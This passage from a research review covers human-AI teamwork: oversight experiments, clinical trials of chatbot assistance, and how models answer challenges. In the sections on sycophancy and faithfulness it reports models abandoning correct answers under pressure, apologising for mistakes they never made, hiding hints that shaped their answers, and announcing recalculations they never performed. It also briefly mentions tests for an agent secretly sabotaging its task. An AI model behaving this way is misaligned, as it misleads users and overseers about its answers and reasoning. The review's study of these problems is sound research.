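*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on which Jain was also lead author, covered a wider range of tasks. Its 1,886 questions came from nine sources and covered expert knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and deception, such as whether an AI agent was secretly sabotaging its task. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and the participants were more than 420 members of the public.

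The researchers left out one set of questions that the AI answered almost perfectly, and used part of the rest to set the rules for combining answers. On the remaining 952 questions, the AI scored 68.9% and the majority vote of unaided people scored 49.9%. Combining the two by confidence gave 69.3%, a gain over the AI alone of 0.4 points, or about four questions, which could easily be due to chance.

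People could add little, because they were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Even a perfect rule for choosing between their answers would have scored about 78%. The AI's confidence was also a poor indicator of which questions people got right and it got wrong. On the deception tasks, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

In the fact-checking study, people beat the AI by about 11 points on the sentences where it was least confident. The main difference in Xu and colleagues' study is that the AI did better than unaided people even on the questions where it was least confident in each source, scoring 37.7% compared with their 28.4%. Handing all of those questions to people would have lowered the score.

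They tried two ways of helping people with these harder questions. The first, called top-two assistance, showed people the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each, much like one of the displays in the 2021 experiments. People's accuracy rose to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI answered correctly, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it got wrong.

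Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance. The evidence for that is mixed. On questions the AI got wrong, the suggestions didn't help people find its mistakes, but people did no worse than before. Individual answers are more direct evidence, because they showed that people fixed on the first suggestion and discounted the second even when it was right. On tedious questions, some people used a suggestion as a shortcut.

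The second method, subtask delegation, split each question into smaller ones, about nine on average. GPT-5-mini answered them all and passed those with confidence below 80% to people. It then combined the answers into a final one. Compared with unaided people, accuracy changed as follows:

- Questions about long texts: up 25 points
- Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions: up 18 points
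- Factual questions that need a web search: up 10 points
- Deception tasks: no change
- Graduate-level science questions: down 41.7 points

The test had only 122 questions, so each figure is based on a small number of them. For the long texts, people received just 0.5% of the subtasks, so most of that 25-point gain probably came from the AI's own answers.

The failure on deception is more informative. When a conversation was about gardening, GPT-5-mini produced subtasks about gardening. It never produced one about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously, so people could not judge the point that mattered. A person who could choose the questions might have asked about it.

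In one set of deception tasks, people were slightly more accurate than the AI (83.3% versus 81.7%). They were good at noticing attempts to manipulate someone, while the AI was better at spotting technical threats. Sending cases to people based on the type of case, instead of the AI's confidence, might make better use of these different strengths. Experts might also add more than members of the public did.

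### Finding what the person has missed

If people can add or use only certain pieces of information, it helps to know which. Jessica Hullman's group at Northwestern University has developed a way to measure this. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, define the value of a piece of information as

best possible score using the person's decisions and the information − best possible score using the person's decisions alone

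The "best possible score" is what a perfect statistician would achieve. In the two-bit example, Bob's estimate of 50% has no value to Alice, but knowing his bit would raise her accuracy by 50 points. The measure can also show where a team wastes information. In data on detecting deepfake videos, the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available value and people's own judgements about 15%. After people saw the AI's predictions, their judgements still contained only about 30%, so they had not used much of the information in those predictions.

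The group tested the measure with 421 people who estimated house prices before and after seeing an AI's prediction. The researchers disguised two of the six facts about each house, its renovation date and a quality rating, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y". One AI used all six facts and another used only the four that people could understand. Both had an average error of about 14%, but the first AI's predictions could give people more new information.

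For the first AI, seeing the prediction alone reduced people's average error by 5.96 percentage points. With SHAP weights added, the reduction was almost the same, at 5.88 points. When the display also highlighted the facts that gave the AI information usually missing from people's estimates, the reduction was 6.94 points. For the second AI, the same display reduced the error by only 5.31 points.

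A one-point improvement is modest, and the researchers had created the information gap themselves by disguising two facts. They also measured improvement over unaided people, which doesn't establish complementary performance. But the result suggests that an explanation should focus on what the person doesn't know, whereas ordinary SHAP weights don't distinguish between familiar and unfamiliar facts.

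In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to text. They trained a language model to read a document alongside an existing recommendation and pick out relevant points the recommendation missed. If an AI had already assessed a scan, for example, these points might be findings in the radiologist's written report.

In their experiment, 232 people judged whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic. Everyone saw a recommendation based on the ratings of one demographic group, and the "right" answer was the majority view of all raters. The other help varied:

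| Extra help | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.8% |
| Points chosen without regard to the recommendation | 48.0% |
| A strong model's direct prediction | 48.2% |
| Points the recommendation had missed | 60.9% |

The direct predictions contained more useful information than any other form of help, but they didn't make people more accurate. People gained more from specific points they could compare with the conversation. The experiment didn't test whether the team beat the strong model, which might have done better alone.

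The method can also leave things out. Two physicians who reviewed its output on heart patients agreed with most of the points, but one noticed that the list omitted a patient's history of heart problems, which a person relying on the list alone would have missed.

Sampura Research, a nonprofit that Jain co-founded after leaving Google DeepMind, plans to extend this work with about $11 million in funding and pledges. It first aims to build better "judges", its term for people, AI systems or combinations of the two that assess whether an AI has behaved correctly and safely. It plans to compare these judges on a public leaderboard, then study how AI companies could use them in training, testing and monitoring. The founders expect people to keep some strengths that complement AI for many years, even as AI overtakes them on most tasks, but the 8.9% figure shows that untrained people can already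 contribute little.

One response is to look for tasks on which people and AI both still do poorly. Manifund's *Human AI Complementarity for Identifying Harm* describes a 2026 project on spotting harm in AI conversations, using tasks on which people and AI each score below 70%. If each scored 70% and their errors were independent, people would be right and the AI wrong in 21% of cases, more than twice the share in the broader test. But low scores can also mean that the labels are disputed, since reasonable people disagree about what counts as harm. A higher score might then only show closer agreement with whoever wrote the labels.

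## Open conversation with language models in medicine and question answering

In most of the experiments so far, the AI made a prediction about a case it had been given, and the person decided whether to accept it. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT starts with no information about the case, and the user chooses what to tell it, what to ask and when to stop. The chatbot may reply with several possibilities or general advice, so the user may never see a single clear prediction to accept or reject.

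Suppose someone with a sudden, severe headache and a stiff neck asks a chatbot what to do. The conversation can fail in three ways:

- The user leaves out an important fact, such as how suddenly the headache began.
- The user describes everything, but the model answers badly and suggests a migraine.
- The model warns of possible bleeding around the brain, but the user decides it is stress and goes back to bed.

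These failures compound, so if users disclose enough information in 80% of conversations, the model answers well in 90% of those, and users adopt a good answer 70% of the time, the chatbot leads them to the right answer in only about 50% of conversations (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7). Testing the model alone on a complete written case measures only the second rate, the 90%.

### Questioning an unreliable assistant

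Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) reported an early success in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI that may be better than its supervisors at the task. To study this problem, the researchers chose tasks on which a model would do better than ordinary participants but worse than experts, and asked the participants to get reliable answers from it.

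One task used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions drawn largely from practice exams for students and professionals. The other used QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Reading a story normally takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had only five minutes, so they had to rely on the model to find information in it. The model was a chat assistant built by Anthropic that often made mistakes. Participants could ask it anything, and could reset the conversation to remove their earlier messages from the model's input.

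On the exam questions, people scored 57.2% alone, the model 65.6% and people using the model 75.4%. On the stories, the scores were 48.6%, 66.9% and 76.8%. Both teams therefore achieved complementary performance.

Participants exchanged an average of about 11 turns with the model on each exam question, and their notes describe how they questioned it:

- They asked for facts and definitions before asking about the question itself, so that a wrong answer wouldn't influence them early on.
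- They asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, resetting the conversation in between, to expose inconsistencies.
- They learned to trust the model's facts but distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning.
- For the stories, they asked for a quotation that contained the answer, then searched the text for it.

The last method made answers easy to verify, and the others gave people evidence about when the model was unreliable. The what-if tools and the loan chatbots gave their users little such evidence and little help verifying answers.

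However, only five people worked on each task, and Bowman and colleagues excluded one from each group for scoring far above the others without help (84% on the exam questions and 89% on the stories). Both had also scored higher than the model. Excluding them kept the model more capable than the participants, as the design required, but the results can't show whether questioning helps someone who already knows more than the model.

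Participants also learned the right answer after every question, which helped them see what strategies worked. Their accuracy barely changed between the first and second halves of the task, so this feedback may not have mattered much. Overconfidence was a bigger problem. When the four participants' combined answer to an exam question had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

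Part of the team's advantage came from using the model well. With a plain prompt, the model scored 57.2% on the exam questions. It scored 65.6% when the researchers showed it five solved examples, had it reason step by step 20 times and let a second program choose the best attempt. Participants often got better results by asking the model for its reasoning in stages. Newer models reason in steps without being asked, so users may gain less from doing this today.

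### A better model helps its users less than expected

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) ran a much larger experiment with questions from the same exam set. The 650 participants answered some questions alone and others with a chatbot. The questions covered mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The chatbot was either GPT-4o, then a strong OpenAI model, or Llama-3.1-8b, a small and much weaker one.

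People using GPT-4o did significantly better on mathematics than people alone but significantly worse than GPT-4o alone. Unlike the 2022 teams, they would have been more accurate if they had copied the question into the chatbot and accepted its answer.

Across all topics, GPT-4o alone was 25 points more accurate than the weaker model. The gap was 9 points among people who went straight to the chatbot and 5 among those who answered first. Chang and colleagues found two opposing reasons for the smaller gaps. Users often gave the model less than the full question, so it performed below its ability. But they also caught some of its mistakes, and the weaker model made more mistakes for them to catch.

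GPT-4o alone averaged 84% across the whole MMLU exam set, according to a public leaderboard that Chang and colleagues cite. That is higher than the successful human-AI teams scored in Bowman and colleagues' study about two years earlier. Participants in that study scored 75.4% individually with their model, and 78.0% when the researchers combined four people's answers.

### Physicians with and without GPT-4

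Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American physicians an hour each to work on up to six written cases based on real patients. All of them could use their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and half could also converse freely with GPT-4 through ChatGPT.

For each case, physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and suggested up to three next steps. Graders marked every part without knowing which group an answer came from. The scores are percentages of the available points, so a physician who scored 75% did not necessarily diagnose three quarters of the patients correctly.

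The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 92% when the researchers gave it each complete case with a prompt they had refined beforehand.

Goh and colleagues suggest that physicians may have needed training in how to prompt the model. Physicians might also have received good suggestions and dismissed them. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial did not test these explanations.

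The scoring may account for some of GPT-4's lead. Twelve of the 19 points for each case went to findings that supported or opposed the diagnoses. A model can list those quickly and thoroughly, while a physician with about ten minutes per case may not write down everything they noticed. The estimate of GPT-4's lead is also imprecise, because the model made only three attempts at each of six cases. It scored 16 percentage points higher than physicians with the usual resources, with a confidence interval from 2 to 30.

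Open access to the same model did help with a different task. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* describes a trial in which 92 physicians decided how to manage five patients, weighing tests and treatments with no single right answer. The review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher and spent about two minutes longer on each case. The two trials used different tasks and scoring, so they don't show why conversation helped in only one. The extra time may itself have improved the answers.

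### Letting the AI or the clinician go first

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tried to fix the problem by adding structure to the conversation. They used the same six cases and scoring as the first trial, with 70 physicians and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. Physicians pasted in the whole case, so they could no longer leave out facts by accident.

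In one group, the AI analysed the case before the physician answered. In the other, physicians answered alone, gave the AI the case and their answers, and then saw its analysis. The AI was also supposed to produce a table showing where the two agreed and disagreed, with criticisms of each diagnosis. Physicians could then ask it anything before giving a final answer.

Average scores were 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians with only the usual resources averaged 75%. The AI alone averaged 87%, with a median of 89.5%, which the abstract presumably rounds to 90%. Neither team beat the AI alone, but the difference between them and the AI was not statistically significant.

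On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for the patient, physicians who saw the AI's analysis before giving their own answers scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first. Those who answered first may have been slower to accept good advice, as the radiologists in earlier research were.

The AI also anchored on the physician's answers. It had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering them, but in a sample of cases where it went second, its own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When it went first and couldn't see any answers, its list included all three diagnoses from a physician who had worked alone on the same case only 3% of the time. An AI that repeats the physician's ideas has less to add, and its agreement looks like independent support when it isn't.

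Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over the earlier trial to the design of the collaboration, because the AI alone scored about the same in both. That is plausible, but the participants also differed in experience, since 9% had never used generative AI, compared with 16% in the earlier trial. The 75% baseline came from physicians who answered first and then saw the AI's analysis, so some of their improvement may have come from looking at the case again. Measuring that effect would have required a group that reconsidered its answers without the AI.

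Questioning the AI was probably not the main cause. A third of the physicians in the group that answered first asked the AI nothing beyond the required steps, yet all of them changed at least one answer after reading its analysis. The trial is better evidence for a structured second opinion than for open conversation.

### Members of the public with medical problems

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested people with much less medical knowledge. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK written scenarios describing a health problem at home. Participants had to choose among five actions, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions that had influenced their choice. One group used GPT-4o, another Llama 3 and a third Command R+. People in a control group used whatever they normally would,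 mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the National Health Service's.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, which makes it possible to see where performance was lost:

| Stage | Relevant condition present |
|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.9% on average |
| Mentioned during the conversation with a user | 66% to 73%, depending on the model |
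| Named in the user's final answer | less than 34.5% |

The drop between the first two rows reflects both users leaving out information and models making mistakes. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely to separate these causes. In 16, the user's first message left out important information, and the user added symptoms later in only 7 of those. In one example of the models' mistakes, two users described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

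The drop between the last two rows occurred mainly because users often didn't adopt the chatbots' relevant suggestions. The chatbots mentioned about 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Users named about 1.3, of which 39% were relevant, so they chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbots' suggestions at random.

The scoring somewhat exaggerates this last drop. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was relevant, which favours longer lists, and users gave shorter lists than the chatbots did. But list length can't explain why the control group, who looked things up instead of using a chatbot, did better than the chatbot users. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies a score of up to about 48%.

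The models alone chose the right action 56.3% of the time on average. Chatbot users did so less than 44.2% of the time, about as often as the control group.

The researchers also had GPT-4o play the patient and talk to the same chatbots. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much more often than real people did. Their scores on individual scenarios did not predict which scenarios real people would find difficult. A developer who tested a chatbot only this way would have missed most of the problem.

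The scenarios also made it easier to give the chatbot the right information than it would be in real life, because everything it needed was written on the participant's screen. A patient at home has to notice a symptom before mentioning it. The models date from 2024, and a newer one might ask better questions, but a higher score on cases that already include all the relevant details wouldn't show whether it did.

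### Trials with newer models

Two trials from 2026 measured uptake more directly by removing the conversation. In each, physicians first answered alone and then saw a fixed answer from a newer model.

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, tested GPT-5 as a diagnostic aid on difficult kidney cases. The 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, could name up to three diagnoses per case. Their lists included the correct diagnosis 37.2% of the time without AI and 57.5% of the time with it, compared with 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

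When a physician's first answer was wrong and GPT-5 was right, the physician corrected the answer in 85 of 178 cases, a RAIR of 48%. After seeing a wrong suggestion, physicians changed a correct first answer to a wrong one in only one of 69 cases. These physicians relied on the AI too little, like the clinicians in the four diagnostic studies where a more accurate AI beat the team.

The group that expected AI help also scored lower on its first answers than the control group (25.4% vs. 37.2%). The groups may have differed by chance, or people may have tried less hard because they knew help was coming. The comparison with the control group is therefore a better measure of the benefit than the improvement from 25.4% to 57.5%.

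In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) showed 46 physicians answers to skin disease questions, along with their sources. The answers came from CORA, a system that searched guidelines, textbooks and case reports and used the model Llama-4 Scout to write its answers. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts imply that CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time.

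RAIR was 64.3% and RSR was 64.6%. Their sum is well above 100%, so physicians could tell good advice from bad to some extent. They still lost more than they gained by overruling CORA, because they rejected its correct answer 61 times and kept their own correct answer over its wrong one only 31 times.

Sources can make an answer easier to check, but they may also make a wrong answer more convincing. When CORA was wrong and the physician's first answer was correct, the physician kept that first answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the sources supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. The sources may not have caused this difference, since a physician who already found CORA's answer persuasive may have read them more generously.

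The table compares the trials. Scores from different rows aren't comparable, because some measure accuracy and others are points for reasoning. In the trials by Goh, Everett and Bean, the "person alone" could use the internet or other references.

| Trial | Person alone | AI alone | Team | Complementary? | What users could ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, exam questions | 57.2% | 65.6% | 75.4% | Yes | Anything |
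| Bowman and colleagues, timed stories | 48.6% | 66.9% | 76.8% | Yes | Anything, within five minutes |
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 92% | 76% | No | Anything |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 87% | 85% | No | Anything, after a set analysis |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second | 75% | 87% | 82% | No | Anything, after a set analysis |
| Bean and colleagues, naming a condition | up to about 48% | 94.9% | less than 34.5% | No | Anything |
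| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 77.1% | 57.5% | No | Nothing |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 87.5% | 82.6% | No | Nothing |

### How much can the person still add?

Both successes in the table come from the oldest and weakest model. In every later trial, the AI alone beat the person alone by at least 12 points. This resembles the dominance trap, but how much the person can add depends on how often the person is right and the AI is wrong.

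In the skin disease trial, the physician was right and CORA wrong in 48 of 736 decisions, or 6.5%. Physicians could therefore have beaten CORA by at most 6.5 points, scoring 94% if they had settled every disagreement correctly. The kidney trial seems to have left more room for physicians to improve on the AI. If GPT-5 was right on 77% of the cases its group saw, the counts imply that only the physician was right in roughly one case in seven. The team fell short there because physicians rejected so much good advice, even though they could have corrected many of GPT-5's errors.

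People probably have less room to improve on the best current models. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared unaided physicians with several models and a medical AI product, Doctorina, on about 150 primary care cases. Anthropic's Opus scored 90.3 out of 100 for choosing tests and 86.6 for initial treatment, while physicians scored 66.9 and 61.2. Graders rated Opus's answer poor or very poor in 4.7% of cases, so even a perfect partner could have prevented such a rating in only about one case in twenty. The study did not test physicians and models together, and the results varied by model. Google's Gemini scored only 1.7 points higher than physicians on treatment.

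In all these comparisons, the AI receives a complete, well-organized case written by someone else. In a clinic, a person has to examine the patient, notice what matters and tell the AI. As models get better at diagnosis, this may become the person's most useful contribution, but a trial based on written cases can't measure it.

Teaching people to use the AI may help with both disclosure and uptake. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial by Qazi and colleagues in a lower-middle-income country, where physicians took a course on AI. Those with a language model then scored 71.4%, and those without scored 42.6%. The gain is much larger than in the American trials, but it comes from comparing physicians with and without a model, so it doesn't measure how much the course contributed.

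In a randomised trial of Prof. Valmed, a newer language model that European regulators have approved for medical use, physicians using the tool diagnosed rheumatic diseases faster but no more accurately, according to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026).

### In working clinics

Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, has tested AI advice on real patients. In the first version, clinicians had to request advice by pressing a button in the patient's electronic record and choosing one of four prepared questions, as *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes. Over three months in 2024, they used it in 46.8% of 78,366 consultations, according to *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*. Use increased over time.

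A later version checked the record automatically and raised alerts. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested this version in a randomised trial with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the AI and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Failures were so rare that the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

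Clinicians with the AI wrote better notes, and experts were more likely to judge their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. The experts also reviewed 1,000 of the most serious alerts and rated the advice in 92% of them as safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these alerts and partly in 57%. The experts thought 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified.

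## How models behave when their answers are challenged

A clinician or patient who doubts a chatbot's answer can ask whether it is sure. The reply is informative only if the model tends to react differently when it is wrong than when it is right. A user learns nothing from challenging a model that defends every answer or changes right and wrong answers equally often.

Even a model that does react differently can end up less accurate. Suppose it answers 100 questions with two options each and gets 80 right. A user challenges every answer, and the model reverses 10% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones:

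- It keeps 72 of the 80 right answers and spoils 8.
- It corrects 6 of the 20 wrong answers and keeps 14.

Following the final answers gives 72 + 6 = 78 right, two fewer than if the model had never been questioned. The model was three times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a right one, but it started with four times as many right answers as wrong ones.

In general, let *a* be the model's accuracy before the challenge, *k* the share of right answers it gives up and *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects. The challenge raises accuracy if

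(1 − *a*) × *c* > *a* × *k*, or *c* ÷ *k* > *a* ÷ (1 − *a*)

For challenges to raise accuracy, a model that is right 80% of the time must correct its wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which it gives up right ones. At 90% accuracy the ratio is nine, and at 95% it is 19. Zhang (2026) makes the same point about models revising their own work in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* When most first answers are right, giving up a small share of them can cancel the gain from correcting a much larger share of the wrong ones.

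Reversals can still be a useful warning that the first answer may be wrong. In the example, the first answer was right in 84% of the cases where the model kept it, but in only 8 of the 14 where the model changed it. The user should not simply adopt the new answer in those 14 cases, but they are worth checking. A user who looked them up and got 11 right would raise the number of correct answers from 80 to 83.

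### The early experiments

*Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) tested ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, on classification questions. After each model answered, a simulated user questioned the answer without giving any evidence. Over 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by about 17 points.

Every model changed a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones but still lost accuracy. GPT-4 behaved much like the model in the example. It was right 88.4% of the time at first, changed 10.4% of its right answers and 30.3% of its wrong ones, and lost 6.4 percentage points. At that initial accuracy, it would have needed to change wrong answers at more than 7.6 times the rate of right ones to become more accurate. Some tasks also had more than two options, so a model could replace one wrong answer with another.

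The wording of the challenge affected how many points the models lost, with an average drop of 7 after "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and 23 after "I don't think so, are you sure?"

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that AI assistants apologised for mistakes they had not made. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The researchers traced sycophancy partly to training on human ratings, which tend to be higher for answers that agree with the user.

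### Room to think again

These losses may depend on how much the model writes before it answers again. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) gave four small open models four-option questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions, and ARC, a set of school science questions. After the models answered, Lee told them "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", let them reply freely and then read their final answers. Lee limited some replies to 96 tokens, or roughly 70 words, and others to 1,024 tokens.

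| Model and questions | Reply limit (tokens) | Accuracy before | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) | Challenge helps if accuracy is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 65.8% | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 | 59% |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 66.0% | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 | 76% |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 70.2% | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 | 63% |
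| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 70.5% | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 | 85.9% | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 | 93% |
| OLMo-2-7B, ARC | 1,024 | 76.6% | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 | 74% |

The last column is *c* ÷ (*c* + *k*), the break-even rule solved for accuracy. With longer replies, the Qwen models corrected many more of their mistakes without giving up many more right answers. All their gains were statistically significant, while OLMo's small loss could be due to chance. The models that Laban and colleagues tested typically answered a challenge in about 36 words, so brief replies may explain some of their losses.

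Thinking again probably helps most when a model can work out the answer, as it can with a sum but not with a date it never learned. On short factual questions, however, *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that challenges without content made models abandon right answers but did not lead them to correct wrong ones. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, found that models gave in to a group most when they could not independently check the answer.

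### Larger models

Lee's models are far smaller than those behind commercial chatbots. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven commercial models, six of them on arithmetic problems with known answers. They also ran each conversation without the user's objection, to account for answers that would have changed anyway.

When a user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5, also from Anthropic, did the reverse, giving up right answers more often by about 17 points.

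When politely challenged, Sonnet often showed users new calculations, while Haiku mostly changed its answer without showing any work. Sonnet's replies included new calculations only 15% of the time when nobody objected, but 70% to 91% of the time under most of the polite objections. Between 85% and 94% of the replies with new calculations ended on the right answer. New calculations in a reply therefore seem to be better evidence that the answer is right than a changed answer alone, though these results come from one type of arithmetic problem.

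Newer models also differ in how well they review their own work when no user objects. In *SIRIS* (2026), thirteen models decided whether recommendations based on a flawed simulation still held, then reviewed their choices. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and introduced 10 errors, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15, a net gain of only two.

*The Doctor Will Agree With You Now* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models by challenging their answers to medical questions with up to four increasingly sceptical messages. On research questions with the options yes, no and maybe, GPT-5 changed 88.4% of its right answers and 68.4% of its wrong ones. It had been right 70.9% of the time at first, which implies that only about 47% of the answers it never changed were right, so users could not have relied on its persistence as a sign of accuracy. Part of the reason may be that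 the models tended to choose "maybe" and stick to it, since "maybe" is hard to argue against even when the evidence supports yes or no.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only model that changed its wrong answers at a higher rate than its right ones, but it changed about 85% of its answers overall. These rates count any change during the conversation, and the experiment had no control condition without objections, so some answers might have changed anyway.

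A model that resists one kind of pressure may yield to another. In *PARROT* (2025), GPT-5 followed a false claim from a supposed authority only 4% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4, but the claim was part of the original question and GPT-5 faced no repeated objections. Huang and Zhang found almost no relationship between how much models changed their moral judgements when a user stated an opposing opinion and how much they changed them when a user merely disputed the answer. A model may also resist at first and yield later. In an example from *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro defended a correct explanation through nine turns and abandoned it at the twelfth.

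### Bringing an argument or evidence

Users can also give a reason for their objection, which should make the challenge more useful if the model can distinguish good reasons from bad ones.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared how four small open models respond to pressure and to evidence. When a user suggested a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?", the models gave up 17% to 74% of their right answers, depending on the model. When the user supplied a reference note with relevant evidence, the models corrected 54% to 64% of their wrong answers. When the user presented the same note as a personal opinion, they corrected only 40% to 56%. A user with a good source may therefore get more errors corrected by quoting it than by restating it as an opinion.

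Unlike the notes in that experiment, a user's reasons often won't support the right answer. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models by following their correct answers with an argument for a wrong option. With reasoning modes switched off, GPT-5.1 gave up 23% of its right answers and Llama-3.1-8B gave up 97%. GPT-5.1's rate rose to 30% when the researchers told it that it had written the argument in an earlier session. The researchers did not test whether good arguments would correct wrong answers, so these figures can't show whether arguing with the models would raise accuracy overall.

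Training models to keep right answers under pressure does not solve the problem. Ma, Zou and colleagues found that it often made models worse at using evidence. On a fact-checking task, the share of right answers that Llama 3.1 gave up fell by 33 percentage points after training, but the share of wrong answers it corrected with evidence also fell, by about 50 points.

Asking models to reflect is not a reliable solution either. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, showed models the answers of a group of peers. When the peers all agreed, they misled a model much more easily than they corrected it. Asking the models to reason step by step, or to reflect before revising, did not reliably help them keep their right answers while still accepting corrections.

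### When a model defends its mistake

A model that keeps a wrong answer may also defend it convincingly. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) found that language models favour an answer they have already chosen but also give opposing advice too much weight. The same model can therefore seem stubborn in one conversation and easily swayed in another.

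A model can be less likely to correct a wrong answer when its earlier reply includes written reasoning for it. Huang and Zhang placed a calculation with one corrupted step in Claude Sonnet 4.6's earlier reply, then disputed the answer. The objection was 29 to 41 percentage points less effective than when the earlier reply gave only the wrong value. Sonnet still corrected the faulty calculation in 57% of replies to one objection and 38% to another, and it abandoned a correct calculation in only 6% and 4%. A change of answer was therefore still evidence that the original was wrong, but in many cases Sonnet would have kept defending the error after a user objected.

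People don't seem to be good at telling when an AI is defending a wrong answer. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people did not become more accurate when they questioned an AI that defended an assigned answer. Users of the language-model loan chatbot kept few of their own correct answers when the AI was wrong. However, neither AI was defending its own mistake.

The large experiment by Kim and colleagues, described earlier, found that explanations written by a language model increased people's reliance on its wrong answers to difficult factual questions. Kim and colleagues report that a small fact-checking study by Si and others, with 16 people per condition, found the same effect.

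### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Asking a chatbot why it gave an answer may not help a user find the flaw. Chatbots usually explain why an answer is correct, which, as Kim and colleagues point out, need not be why the model produced it.

A model's account of its reasoning is faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. Researchers test this by adding a hint to a question, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours option A. If the model switches to A because of the hint, a faithful account should mention it. Anthropic researchers found in 2025 that reasoning models often used such hints without mentioning them.

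In later tests, thirty models followed wrong hints less often than right ones, and were more likely to acknowledge a wrong hint when they did follow it. This is somewhat reassuring for a user looking for errors, but the results depend heavily on which AI judges the transcripts, and many commercial models now show only a summary of their reasoning.

A user's objection can work like one of these hints. In one of Huang and Zhang's transcripts, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly traced a calculation through 54 rounds. After the user stated the opposite opinion, the model announced a recalculation but didn't show one, and changed its answer to a wrong value. From the reply alone, the user would think the model had found a mistake, but nothing had changed except that the user had disagreed.

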